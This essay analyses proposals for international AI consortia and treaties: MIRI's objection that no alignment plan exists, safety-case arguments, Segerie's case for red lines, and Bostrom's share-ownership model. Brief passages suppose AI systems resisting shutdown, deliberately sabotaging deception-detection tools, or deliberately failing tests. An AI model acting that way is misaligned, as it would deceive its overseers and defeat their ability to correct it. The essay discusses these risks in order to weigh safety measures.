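1. A consortium changes who builds advanced AI and how much pressure the builders are under.
2. Nobody yet knows how to align a superintelligence, and a treaty does not supply the knowledge.
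3. A consortium without a technical plan will therefore either build something unsafe or stall.

Most of the disagreement is about the third step's assumption that the consortium could not work out an alignment plan with the time and money it had gained.

### Who makes the argument

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit, state the objection most bluntly. They mean the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, literally. In *March to Stop Superintelligence*, a call for a demonstration in Washington, they apply that claim to any group that builds superintelligence with "anything remotely like current techniques".

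*Why not use international cooperation to build AI safely*, on the book's website, argues that a joint project would be no safer, just as an international team of alchemists can't turn lead into gold any better than a single alchemist can. It says a joint project would have time to be careful only if all other projects were banned, and that the joint project would then be the remaining danger. *Isn’t it smarter to rush ahead* argues that good intentions would not help either, because an AI's preferences "aren't sneezed onto it by whoever's standing closest".

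Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that officials could keep refusing research proposals. The head of an international laboratory might have to turn down thousands of them over several decades, while scientists promised a cure for cancer if the rules were relaxed a little. They point out that operators at Chernobyl had attempted their safety test in 1982, 1984 and 1985 before the 1986 attempt that destroyed the reactor. NASA had postponed Challenger's last launch several times. They conclude that people will tolerate about three delays.

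Two disasters are weak evidence for a limit of three, since few people remember the launches that went well after many delays. In 1995 NASA called off a launch of the shuttle Columbia six times before it flew safely. But by then NASA had learned from Challenger, and an AI project might not survive its first disaster to learn from it. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they are less sure about institutions than about AI.

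Their MIRI colleagues Aaron Scher, David Abecassis and others make a more cautious case in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). They mention joint development, citing Brundage's plan and MAGIC, as one alternative to the halt they propose. They reply that nobody, including regulators and international bodies, knows how to align advanced AI. Developers have not managed easier tasks, such as stopping models from lying to users or being talked out of their rules. Scher and colleagues think that even a 10 per cent chance of extinction would justify a halt, so their case doesn't depend on the near-certainty expressed in the book's title.

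The evidence from today's models counts less against a consortium than it seems to, because companies have failed at these tasks while racing one another, and supporters of a consortium could reply that the race is part of the reason. But nobody has shown that the same researchers would succeed with more time.

Forum critics of *A Narrow Path* have mostly criticized its enforcement and definitions. One reader broadly agreed with the plan but thought it should end with the enhancement of human intelligence, which Yudkowsky and Soares also recommend. In a separate discussion, a supporter of an international coalition hoped for a lead of ten years or more, enough to invest heavily in alternatives to today's methods. In the forum comment closest to the objection, a reader replied that such alternatives might not prove both safer and workable even in ten years, particularly if researchers did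 not use AI to speed up the work.

### A treaty with no laboratory

Yudkowsky and Soares want to ban building superintelligence for now. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies their book, defines superintelligence as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. A new International Superintelligence Agency would enforce the ban. The draft prohibits training runs above 10^24 FLOP, the same limit as MAGIC's, and runs above 10^23 FLOP that further train existing models. Developers would have to report runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP in advance, and the agency could refuse them if it did not get enough access to the data.

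The agency could also pause one of these smaller runs, or a whole class of them, if monitoring revealed "worrisome" capabilities or behaviour. The pause would last until the agency judged it safe to continue. This rule is loosely worded, but it specifies what triggers a pause, who decides, which runs it covers, how long it lasts and what must happen before training resumes. No consortium plan specifies all five, although consortia would be training much larger models.

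MAGIC and the draft treaty are closer than the alchemist comparison suggests, since both would outlaw large training runs worldwide until somebody knows how to make the results safe. The main difference is that MAGIC would keep one laboratory working above the limit. The draft treaty allows exceptions for purposes such as safety evaluations, medicine and self-driving cars, if two-thirds of the agency's 15-member council agree and its director considers them safe.

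The draft has no technical plan for alignment either. Members would have to fund the agency's regular budget, but contributions to alignment research would be voluntary. The draft also restricts research into AI "paradigms beyond machine learning", because a new method might get around limits on computing power. This restriction could cover some of the alternatives that MAGIC was meant to explore. The agency could let such work continue under supervision, or ban it.

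The treaty would last indefinitely, and it has no test for deciding that alignment is solved. Removing the ban on superintelligence would take an amendment, which any member could block, but a majority of the council could raise the limit on training runs. Keeping that limit in place would therefore take some of the resolve that Yudkowsky and Soares doubt a laboratory's officials would have, although the council would have no staff waiting to build the next model.

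Scher and colleagues developed the idea into a fuller agreement led by the United States and China. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), both countries would at first have to agree on every decision, so either could keep the limits in place. The agreement explicitly permits research that neither advances general capabilities nor makes cheating harder to detect.

Andrea Miotti, who co-wrote both the MAGIC proposal and *A Narrow Path*, now campaigns for a ban on superintelligence too. In *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, Miotti (2026) argues that no country has an interest in building AI that could wipe out humanity. *A Narrow Path* had already proposed a 20-year ban alongside its joint laboratory.

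### The technical commitments in each proposal

If a consortium's rules stood in for a technical plan, its founding text would contain little about how to make AI safe. The proposals vary in how much they contain on this subject.

| Proposal | Technical commitment | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|
| The Island | None beyond proof of safety before sale | No method for producing the proof |
| MAGIC | Interpretable, bounded designs, with two examples in a footnote | The designs are part of its mandate; the examples are optional |
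| A Narrow Path | A science of intelligence, including ways to measure it, and AI that is safe by design | Needed before anyone raises the ceiling on capabilities, but without a chosen method |
| Brundage's merger | Safety research with help from AI, and an agreed approach to scaling | The members would write the plan later |
| Belfield's partnership | Tests and safety cases | No alignment research of its own |
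| Centre for Future Generations | Interpretability, designs with mathematical guarantees, and reliable reasoning | Part of a protected share of resources |
| Intelsat for AGI | Extensive testing, and limits on what the AI's constitution may contain | The method is left to the contractor |
| Bengio's network | Safe and defensive AI, possibly including systems that only answer questions | The purpose is fixed but the method is open |
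| Oxford blueprint | Neglected approaches to trustworthy AI | Optional |

MAGIC's footnote is more specific than its main text about what the consortium's researchers might try. "Cognitive emulation" means building systems that imitate human reasoning, so that people can predict their limits. Conjecture, the company where Miotti then worked, was pursuing this approach. The "open agency" model separates the part of a system that represents the world from the parts that plan and act. Hausenloy and colleagues add that people are themselves human-level systems that have not caused human extinction. This shows that such minds can exist, but people can't copy themselves or think a thousand times faster, and the example doesn't extend to superintelligence.

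According to the same footnote, none of these designs could compete with ordinary black-box models that had more computing power. MAGIC's monopoly would protect the designs from that competition, so its governance would be necessary for its technical work rather than a substitute for it.

Another of MAGIC's footnotes weakens that defence. In some versions, safety research outside the consortium would cover interpretability, formal proofs that a system stays within bounds, and ultimately alignment with human values. MAGIC would need those proofs to keep building. If outsiders had to supply them, the consortium would depend on people it did not fund, who could not train models of comparable size.

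*A Narrow Path* has a similar problem with timing. It places the joint laboratory, GUARD, in the second of its three phases but leaves the science of intelligence until the third. GUARD's researchers would start work near a dangerous limit before anyone could measure how close they were, unless they developed that science themselves as they worked.

The Centre for Future Generations has the most detailed research list. Its report on the science of safe AI names three signs of a safer model: people can understand its decisions ("interpretable"), correct it or shut it down ("corrigible"), and keep it within set limits ("boundable"). The later blueprint's examples of foundational research include work on interpretability and limits but no programme on correction. This is a significant gap, because a capable system that resists being switched off is the central danger. The list is illustrative,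 so the laboratory could add a programme on correction.

The objection is strongest against Intelsat for AGI. Testing can reveal a fault in a model, but it doesn't remove the fault or prevent the next one. In Forethought's January 2026 note, MacAskill writes that most of the gains would come from giving one project a monopoly and preventing the leading country from sliding into dictatorship, neither of which is a way of aligning an AI. The same objection can also be made against Belfield's partnership and the Oxford blueprint, where even the promising research is optional. Brundage does include agreeing on a technical approach as a step in his project, but he leaves the choice of approach to the members.

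### Alignment at the end of 2026

A consortium founded now would still have no proven method for aligning a superintelligence. In late 2025, Scher and colleagues wrote that researchers could sometimes identify and activate features inside a model, but could not adjust its weights by hand to give it a particular goal. No one could predict with certainty how a model would act in situations unlike its training, either. Improving alignment was one of the main reasons Anthropic delayed its next model in November 2026.

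Scher and colleagues expect much harder problems to appear only in systems so capable that people could not recover from a failure. This is a particular difficulty for a consortium like MAGIC, which plans to learn on weaker models first. Its researchers could test a method many times on those models and still not know whether it would work on the first model that could escape their control.

Yudkowsky and Soares think AI developers are in a worse position than the operators at Chernobyl, who had a well-understood reactor and safety manuals that they neglected. No comparable manual exists for AI, so even a consortium with careful staff would have no safety instructions to follow.

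Brundage and MacAskill both expect AI systems to do much of the safety research, and relying on AI for this work adds another risk. If a model deliberately weakened a tool for detecting deception, the researchers would trust a tool that didn't work. A consortium would therefore need people who can check the research without relying on the same model.

### Can a consortium buy enough time?

Supporters can answer that countries can sign a treaty before anyone knows how to align a superintelligence. Miotti argued in *Taking control* that a worldwide cap on computing power would let MAGIC study how to control powerful AI without being drawn into a race. MIRI similarly argues that a ban would provide "breathing room" for research into the safe design of superhuman minds. Physicists also eventually succeeded where the alchemists failed. In 2025 an international collaboration at CERN reported that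 collisions between lead nuclei in its accelerator had produced gold, though this took centuries of physics and the amount was too small for any practical use.

Hausenloy and colleagues offer more recent precedents. The Montreal Protocol phased out chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, and industry switched to safer ones. Restrictions on leaded petrol likewise helped unleaded petrol, which was less competitive at first. These cases show that a ban can create demand for a safer technology. But unleaded petrol existed before leaded petrol, and chemists already knew of possible replacements for the ozone-damaging chemicals when governments signed the protocol, whereas no safe superintelligence exists.

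No one knows how much time would be enough. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Axios, in *First look* (2026), that delaying superintelligence would give society more time to prepare and to solve the problems it raises. His co-author Thomas Larsen suggested spreading its development over perhaps a decade. Their plan would slow research while distributing power among more companies and countries, so it would not need a single consortium. Scher and colleagues think the halt might have to last for decades. They estimate that an American pause would provide about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that an American-Chinese agreement without worldwide enforcement would provide a couple of years.

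By those figures, this reply fully applies only to MAGIC and *A Narrow Path*, because their limits would cover every country capable of catching up. It could also apply fully to Intelsat for AGI if China joined or accepted the limits. Otherwise, Intelsat for AGI would gain only months, as would Belfield's partnership and Brundage's merger, unless they built up a much larger lead first. MacAskill thinks that even pauses of a few months could be hugely valuable. That is plausible if alignment turns out to be fairly easy, but such pauses would be of little use if researchers needed a new science.

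The European laboratory and the Oxford partnership would not provide more time for alignment research, since other developers would continue as before. Their defence has to rest on the research they would do. Bengio proposed his network partly for a world in which restraint had already failed, so the case for it can't depend on extra time either.

*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) argues that technical alignment cannot fully solve AI safety, because people have trouble specifying what they want, technical guarantees have limits, and an AI's behaviour depends on the society in which it operates. On this view, technical work should complement political and institutional measures rather than replace them. This helps defend consortia against the charge that governance distracts from the real problem. But it also means that a halt "until alignment is solved" might never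 end, and that a consortium would need strong oversight even after a technical breakthrough.

### Should a treaty choose the technique?

A founding treaty is a poor place to specify how to train an AI. Governments take years to negotiate a treaty and often need unanimity to change it, while the leading training methods may stay in use for only a few years. A 2023 treaty that specified reinforcement learning from human feedback, then the standard technique, would have committed governments to a method that Janků and colleagues considered inadequate a year later.

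Several proposals would leave room for new science. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) recommends a treaty that has the power to pause development and can adapt to ongoing research. In *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (2024), Duncan Cass-Beggs and colleagues propose that countries agree quickly on a basic convention and improve the detailed protocols over time. Their proposed institutions could include a scientific commission and a joint laboratory. A treaty could also refer to a research agenda that scientists revise. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) covers topics such as assessing the risk of losing control, measuring AI risks and checking that a system's stated purpose is the right one.

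A flexible treaty still has to assign the work. It could require the consortium to publish a research plan within a year of opening, fund several competing approaches, and ask outside scientists every year which had failed. None of that would commit members to a particular technique. But if the treaty didn't specify who was responsible for the plan, members could use its flexibility as an excuse for not having one.

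This reply is strongest for the Centre for Future Generations' proposal. Its laboratory would run several programmes at once, with outside reviews and dedicated funding for foundational work, so one failed approach would not end the effort. The reply works in part for MAGIC, whose mandate points researchers towards interpretable and bounded designs, although nobody has the task of choosing between them. Brundage's members would have to agree on an approach, but his essay doesn't specify what happens if they can't. The reply is much weaker for Intelsat for AGI. Its contractor must follow a scaling policy, which governs when to build a larger model but doesn't require anyone to find out how to align it. The Oxford blueprint and Belfield's partnership don't assign that task to anyone either.

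### A firm stop instead of a plan

A consortium could also admit that it has no technical alignment plan and promise to stop before it needs one. This removes the danger, raised in the third step of the objection, that the consortium will build something unsafe. The only remaining possibility is that the project will stall, which is an acceptable outcome if its members fear extinction.

Anthropic has said that the difficulty of alignment could be anywhere from "very easy to impossible". Hastings-Woodhouse describes how a centralised project might therefore keep gathering evidence on the difficulty, forecast whether it was likely to solve alignment before it had smarter-than-human AI, and halt development if it was not.

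The weakness is that the project might stop too late. The forum post *There is a solution to AI's existential risk problem* proposed a treaty with commitments that would take effect once AI reached dangerous capabilities, and a commenter asked whether the idea was to "race to the brink" and hope to stop there. This is a serious problem for Intelsat for AGI, which would speed up to gain a lead. MAGIC would start with existing capabilities and advance slowly, so it would have more chance of noticing the danger in time to stop.

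Janků and colleagues describe four kinds of argument for a safety case, and these suggest an earlier place to stop. For a weak system, the developer can argue that the system cannot cause a catastrophe. For a stronger one, it can argue that its controls would prevent a catastrophe even if the system tried to cause one. If neither argument works, the developer has to show that the system is trustworthy even though it could do great harm. For systems far beyond human ability, the developer may have to rely on the judgement of AI advisers that it has good reason to trust.

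Only the last two arguments require the developer to have largely solved alignment. A consortium could therefore agree to train models for as long as it could defend one of the first two, and to stop before it had to rely on a model being aligned. It would still need tests that a model couldn't deliberately fail, and a wide margin for error. But it could do useful work in medicine or materials with limited systems while researchers looked for a way to build more capable ones safely.

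MAGIC is closest to such a rule, because it would have to stop whenever it could not prove safety, though the proposal doesn't say who would enforce the requirement. GUARD's ceiling below superintelligence has a similar effect. The Centre for Future Generations could put the rule in its safety framework, and MacAskill's members could put it in their scaling policy. Brundage and Belfield already want developers to write safety cases, so they would only have to specify which arguments were acceptable. The rule fits Bengio's network badly, because people would have to trust the superhuman systems its laboratories are supposed to build to defeat a rogue AI. The Oxford blueprint would not require its members to stop.

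The case for keeping a laboratory open during a long stop has also weakened since 2023. MAGIC was going to begin by experimenting on models at GPT-4's level, then the largest available. Researchers now have far more capable models, which they could study for years without training anything larger. The ban that Yudkowsky and Soares propose would allow much of this work, but their draft relies on voluntary contributions to fund it.

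## The objection that the feasible version would not improve safety

Even a well-designed stopping rule is useless if governments fund a project without it, and Charbel-Raphaël Segerie argues in a mid-2026 post on the forum LessWrong that they probably would. The "CERN for AI" that looks politically realistic would, in Segerie's view, be a new laboratory trying to catch up, which would do little for safety. The version that would help, a pause combined with a merger of the leading companies, is unlikely to happen. Segerie therefore calls the idea a distraction and wants governments to agree on prohibitions first and then set up an inspectorate.

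Segerie has a stake in that alternative. He runs CeSIA, a French AI safety organisation, and started the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which 12 Nobel laureates have endorsed, according to Segerie's CV (2026). He also co-wrote the Oxford blueprint, which proposed such a catch-up laboratory. The blueprint defends the laboratory mainly as a way to protect sovereignty, so the two positions do not quite contradict each other. But Abecassis and colleagues also promise members more weight in global AI governance, and the post treats that promise with much more suspicion. Segerie may have changed his mind, or he may never have agreed with everything in the blueprint.

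### Three projects under one name

Segerie's first complaint is that people who ask for a CERN for AI could mean any of three things:

- **A pause and a merger:** The leading companies stop racing and develop AI together. Segerie would support a credible offer of this kind.
- **A new laboratory:** Governments build their own frontier models. Without a pause elsewhere, he expects these to stay two or three generations behind.
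- **A research centre:** Scientists study safety but cannot make any company act on what they find.

He doubts the merger because company chiefs have too much ego, and because combining rival firms is far harder than creating a new institution. Even France's Mistral, which he considers generations behind, would resist joining. He also thinks almost nobody argues openly for this version, because they would have to say the word "pause". He overstates this, since MAGIC and *A Narrow Path* both combine a joint laboratory with strict limits on everyone else. But European governments have put their money into catching up, for example through the EU's Frontier AI Initiative.

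The argument depends on the belief that a catastrophe may be only months or years away, which makes stopping dangerous work more urgent than founding a laboratory. It also depends on the belief that AI safety is limited mainly by a lack of enforcement and political will, rather than by a shortage of research. Someone who expects slower progress, or who thinks the science is the harder part, could reasonably prefer the laboratory.

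The second belief is only partly right. In November 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems (The Straits Times, *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026). Enforcement may well be the more urgent problem now, but it can't fix these shortcomings, and how long any stop lasted would depend on research.

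### Red lines first, inspectors next

A red line is a limit that no developer may cross, whatever the benefits. Segerie wants countries to agree on several immediately and then create an agency modelled on the IAEA to verify compliance. His campaign left the agency out of its public appeal because "IAEA for AI" sounded too technocratic to attract wide support.

Segerie argues that support for red lines is already growing. Companies that signed the Seoul commitments in 2024 agreed to define the risks they would consider intolerable, and China's premier, Li Qiang, has said that AI development needs a line nobody may cross. The difficulty is deciding where to draw it. Segerie criticises OpenAI's "critical" threshold for AI self-improvement, which requires progress to run at five times its earlier pace for several months, while Anthropic's threshold requires only a doubling. Seven months at five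 times the earlier pace would bring almost three years' worth of progress before OpenAI's threshold took effect.

Segerie says international regimes usually develop in the order he proposes, with a political agreement first and the technical details later. The ozone treaties fit this pattern, since governments signed a general convention in 1985 and agreed on specific cuts in the Montreal Protocol two years later. The nuclear example fits less well, because the IAEA began work in 1957, eleven years before the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which greatly extended its inspections, opened for signature. Governments could therefore start an AI inspectorate before they agree on every prohibition.

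An inspectorate would also need someone to enforce its findings. Lawfare's study of how the IAEA and its chemical weapons counterpart dealt with Iran, Syria and Russia concludes that plans for an AI agency must account for the problems these bodies faced. Syria joined the chemical weapons ban in 2013 and gave up its declared stockpile, but investigators later found that its air force had used sarin in 2017. Brundage's *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an "IAEA for AI"* (June 2025) argues that even an agency with access to the largest data centres would not be enough to prevent international crises over AI. The same month, the IAEA's board declared Iran in breach of its obligations, and Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the next day.

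Segerie rejects a research centre because it would have no power to enforce rules. An agency like the IAEA would have little such power of its own, since member states decide how to respond when a country breaks the rules. One possible sanction is to cut off the country's access to chips, as Belfield suggests.

Belfield also presents an inspectorate and a joint laboratory as "two reinforcing institutions", according to Future of Life Institute. This is a good answer to the claim that governments must choose between them, because nobody outside a consortium run by its member governments has the power to stop a training run, and an inspectorate with a wider membership could have that power. It doesn't fully answer the charge of distraction, though, because ministers who spend two years negotiating over who hosts a laboratory have less time for anything else.

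### Bostrom's alternative: shares instead of a treaty

The philosopher Nick Bostrom also doubts that governments will create a joint project in time. He proposes that AGI companies sell shares worldwide, a plan he calls "open global investment". The companies would still develop AGI, and their host government would still regulate them. Bostrom calls the plan very imperfect and close to the status quo, since anyone can already buy shares in Alphabet or Meta.

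The model works with one leading company or several, and he does not favour either version. In the one-company version, a firm he calls AGI Corp buys up its competitors with the American government's help. Foreign governments may also invest, with each country's stake perhaps capped at 20 per cent. The American government promises not to nationalise the company or force foreign owners to sell, and AGI Corp spreads its data centres over several countries to make seizure harder.

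Bostrom argues against an AGI project modeled on CERN or Intelsat largely because it could be slow to set up. A treaty could take years, while company law and stock markets already exist. He also argues that the present developers would rather sell shares than make way for a public project, and that private investors would supply money that governments might struggle to find.

Bostrom considers Intelsat closer to his own model, but states would normally own an Intelsat for AGI. He wants rich and influential individuals to own shares as well, because they would lose money if the host government seized the company and would therefore lobby against a seizure.

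None of these designs stops rivals unless every capable country also agrees to close its own projects, and Bostrom suspects countries willing to go that far might equally accept a shared company. He admits they might not. China, for example, might close its laboratories for an intergovernmental project but not for an American firm.

Bostrom also uses the Gini coefficient to argue that share ownership is fairer than nationalisation. The coefficient runs from 0, when everyone owns the same amount, to 1, when one person owns everything. He puts it at about 0.90 to 0.92 for global share ownership. If the United States nationalised AGI and every American had an equal stake, 4.2 per cent of the world's people would own all of it, and the coefficient would be about 0.96 (1 − 0.042).

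That comparison concerns ownership, but safety decisions depend on votes. Bostrom's example, which he says is only illustrative, has three classes of shares, with 1, 10 and 1,000 votes each. If founders held 1 per cent of the company's shares, all in the top class, and everyone else held one-vote shares, the founders would have 91 per cent of the votes. Foreign investors could therefore own most of the company and still not have enough votes to delay a training run.

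### Who could stop AGI Corp?

The host government would provide most of the safety provisions in Bostrom's model. It could block a product, vet technical staff, or halt work on more advanced models until the company met safety and security standards. Because AI may advance faster than anyone can write regulations, he suggests placing officials inside the company or creating a board to monitor it continuously.

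Bostrom's model gives the government a clearer power to stop than most consortium plans provide. Bostrom sets out who decides, what stops and, in outline, what permits a restart, but doesn't specify the standards or any finding that would oblige the government to act. The model also has no safety division and reserves no money for alignment research.

The main advantage of regulating private development over forming a consortium is that the regulator need not own the project. Bostrom describes a kind of dual veto, in which both the company and the government have to approve each step. The separation is weaker in the one-company version because the government would be suppressing AGI Corp's competitors and collecting most of the tax on its profits, and might also own shares, so both the company and the government would gain from an early release.

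Bostrom would combine his governance model with a licence for a single company if competition would otherwise leave a leading developer no time to pause. The remote switches he proposes for data centres are meant to protect investors from expropriation, so the countries holding the keys would need a separate agreement to use the switches against a dangerous AI model.

Wider investment could also make the race worse, because a company that can raise money from the whole world can afford a larger training run. One reader suggested that countries buy only shares already trading on the market, which would give the developers no new capital.

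Events in 2026 showed how much the model depends on the US government. Foreign shareholders would have had no vote on the June order that cut foreigners off from Anthropic's most advanced models. ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026) reports that Donald Trump told the United Nations on 22 September that the United States "rejects" global attempts to regulate AI and that he would not stifle its growth. Under Bostrom's model, Trump's government would have decided whether to halt an American company's training run.

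### Must a country build AI to influence it?

Supporters of a European laboratory reply to Segerie that countries unable to build AI will have little say in how others build it. Reddel and Pataki cite a warning by former Italian prime minister Mario Draghi that Europe risks total dependence on foreign models. In Science|Business, Morten Irgens and Holger Hoos, another author of the Oxford blueprint, present a CERN for AI as a way for Europe to take control of a key technology and shape its own future.

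*Europe 2031*, a fictional scenario by a group of AI researchers, made the same case in June 2026. In it, Europe becomes economically and politically irrelevant because it fails to compete at the frontier. Jahangir (2026) points out in *Is Europe Getting AI Wrong?* that the American order restricting Anthropic's models came within days of the scenario's publication. The scenario had placed a similar event in 2029.

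The order is good evidence that dependence is dangerous, but weaker evidence that a laboratory would improve safety. A European model two generations behind would have kept hospitals and ministries running while the American models were unavailable, but would not have given Europe any control over what Anthropic trained next. Segerie reads *Europe 2031* in the opposite way from its supporters, as a story about a Europe that pursues sovereignty and neglects to build leverage. ASML's chipmaking machines probably give Europe more leverage than a second-rank model would.

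Countries without a public frontier laboratory have also got other governments to listen to them. *Charbel-Raphaël's Shortform* reports that France persuaded the UN Security Council to treat loss of control over AI as a matter of international peace and security for the first time. France asked for independent evaluation of models, oversight and legal liability for companies. Britain has used its AI Security Institute and its coming presidency of the G20 to start its own negotiations. But both countries, unlike Canada or South Korea, have permanent seats on the Security Council, and neither has yet persuaded the United States to accept a binding rule.

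### What changed in 2026

MacAskill answers the charge that a joint project is unrealistic by arguing that politics can shift suddenly, and that a detailed plan is worth having if it does. Brundage had made a similar point when he complained of the idea's low "policy readiness level". Events in 2026 support them on how fast politics can move, but politics moved mostly in Segerie's direction.

In February, delegations from more than 80 countries met at a summit in New Delhi. Sam Altman said there that the world might need something like an IAEA for AI, and the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind also argued for global oversight. The governments' declaration was less ambitious. It created no legal obligations and, according to CeSIA's *Sept chakras et zéro contrainte pour l'IA*, used the word "voluntary" 15 times.

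In June, the same three company chiefs then called for a US-led coalition to set rules and standards, according to PYMNTS's *Leading AI Execs Call for U.S.-led Coalition to Set AI Rules* (2026). By July each had published a plan. Constantin (2026) found in *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* that all three wanted independent testing and a US-led body but disagreed about Washington's role. Ruberry (2026) reported in *OpenAI calls for global US-led coalition on AI safety* that OpenAI repeated the call on 21 September.

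A pause also became easier to discuss. By mid-September, Altman and Dario Amodei agreed that AI development needed to slow down, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). On 23 September, both told the Security Council that their companies would slow down if they recognised a threat, although ABC News noted that both companies had released new models in the week since the first appeals.

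On 2 December, AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026) summarised an Axios report that Amodei had proposed mandatory audits and a wait of 60 to 90 days before a developer uses a new model to help build the next one. He also suggested that governments be able to block training. David Sacks, a White House adviser, called the plan regulatory capture, meaning that the rules would serve the companies proposing them.

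The version Segerie thinks would help combines a pause with a merger. The pause gained prominent supporters within a year, but the merger did not, since the companies proposed standards, testing and limits on separate developers. A finished draft of an inspection treaty would have been more useful to diplomats in 2026 than one of a consortium agreement. A serious accident could change that, which is the kind of sudden shift MacAskill has in mind.

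Governments have moved more slowly than Segerie hoped. His campaign asked for an international agreement on red lines by the end of 2026, and in its funding request on Manifund it set September as the target for a UN General Assembly resolution. At the start of December, the most prominent government initiative was a British one with a target of 2027.

### The Manchester Compact

Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, first offered to use the G20 presidency to broker an agreement in September, presenting Britain as an honest broker, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*. On 30 November Burnham gave the proposal a name, the Manchester Compact, and a principle, that humans must always retain control over AI systems. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails:

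1. AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
2. Developers are open about the risks and report incidents quickly.
3. Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
4. AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The second and third guardrails would give outsiders more than most consortium proposals do. The first is a goal, and judging by the AI Security Institute's warning, nobody can yet guarantee it for more powerful systems. As announced, the Compact has no red line in Segerie's sense, because no stated finding would require a developer to stop. It also has no inspectorate and no penalty for refusing a check. The Institute is due to publish draft standards before the G20 meets in Miami, which could supply some of the missing detail.

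Agreement will be difficult. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), relaying a Politico report, describes American reservations, Chinese ambitions, pressure from technology companies and a very tight timetable. Britain intends to seek international agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). If the talks stall, Britain could end up with neither an international agreement nor a law of its own.

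A compact without the United States would leave out the government with the most power over the leading companies. It could still help the countries that signed, for instance by setting common terms for any laboratory they built together. The announcement refers only to "developers", so the negotiators would have to decide whether that includes a laboratory owned by governments.
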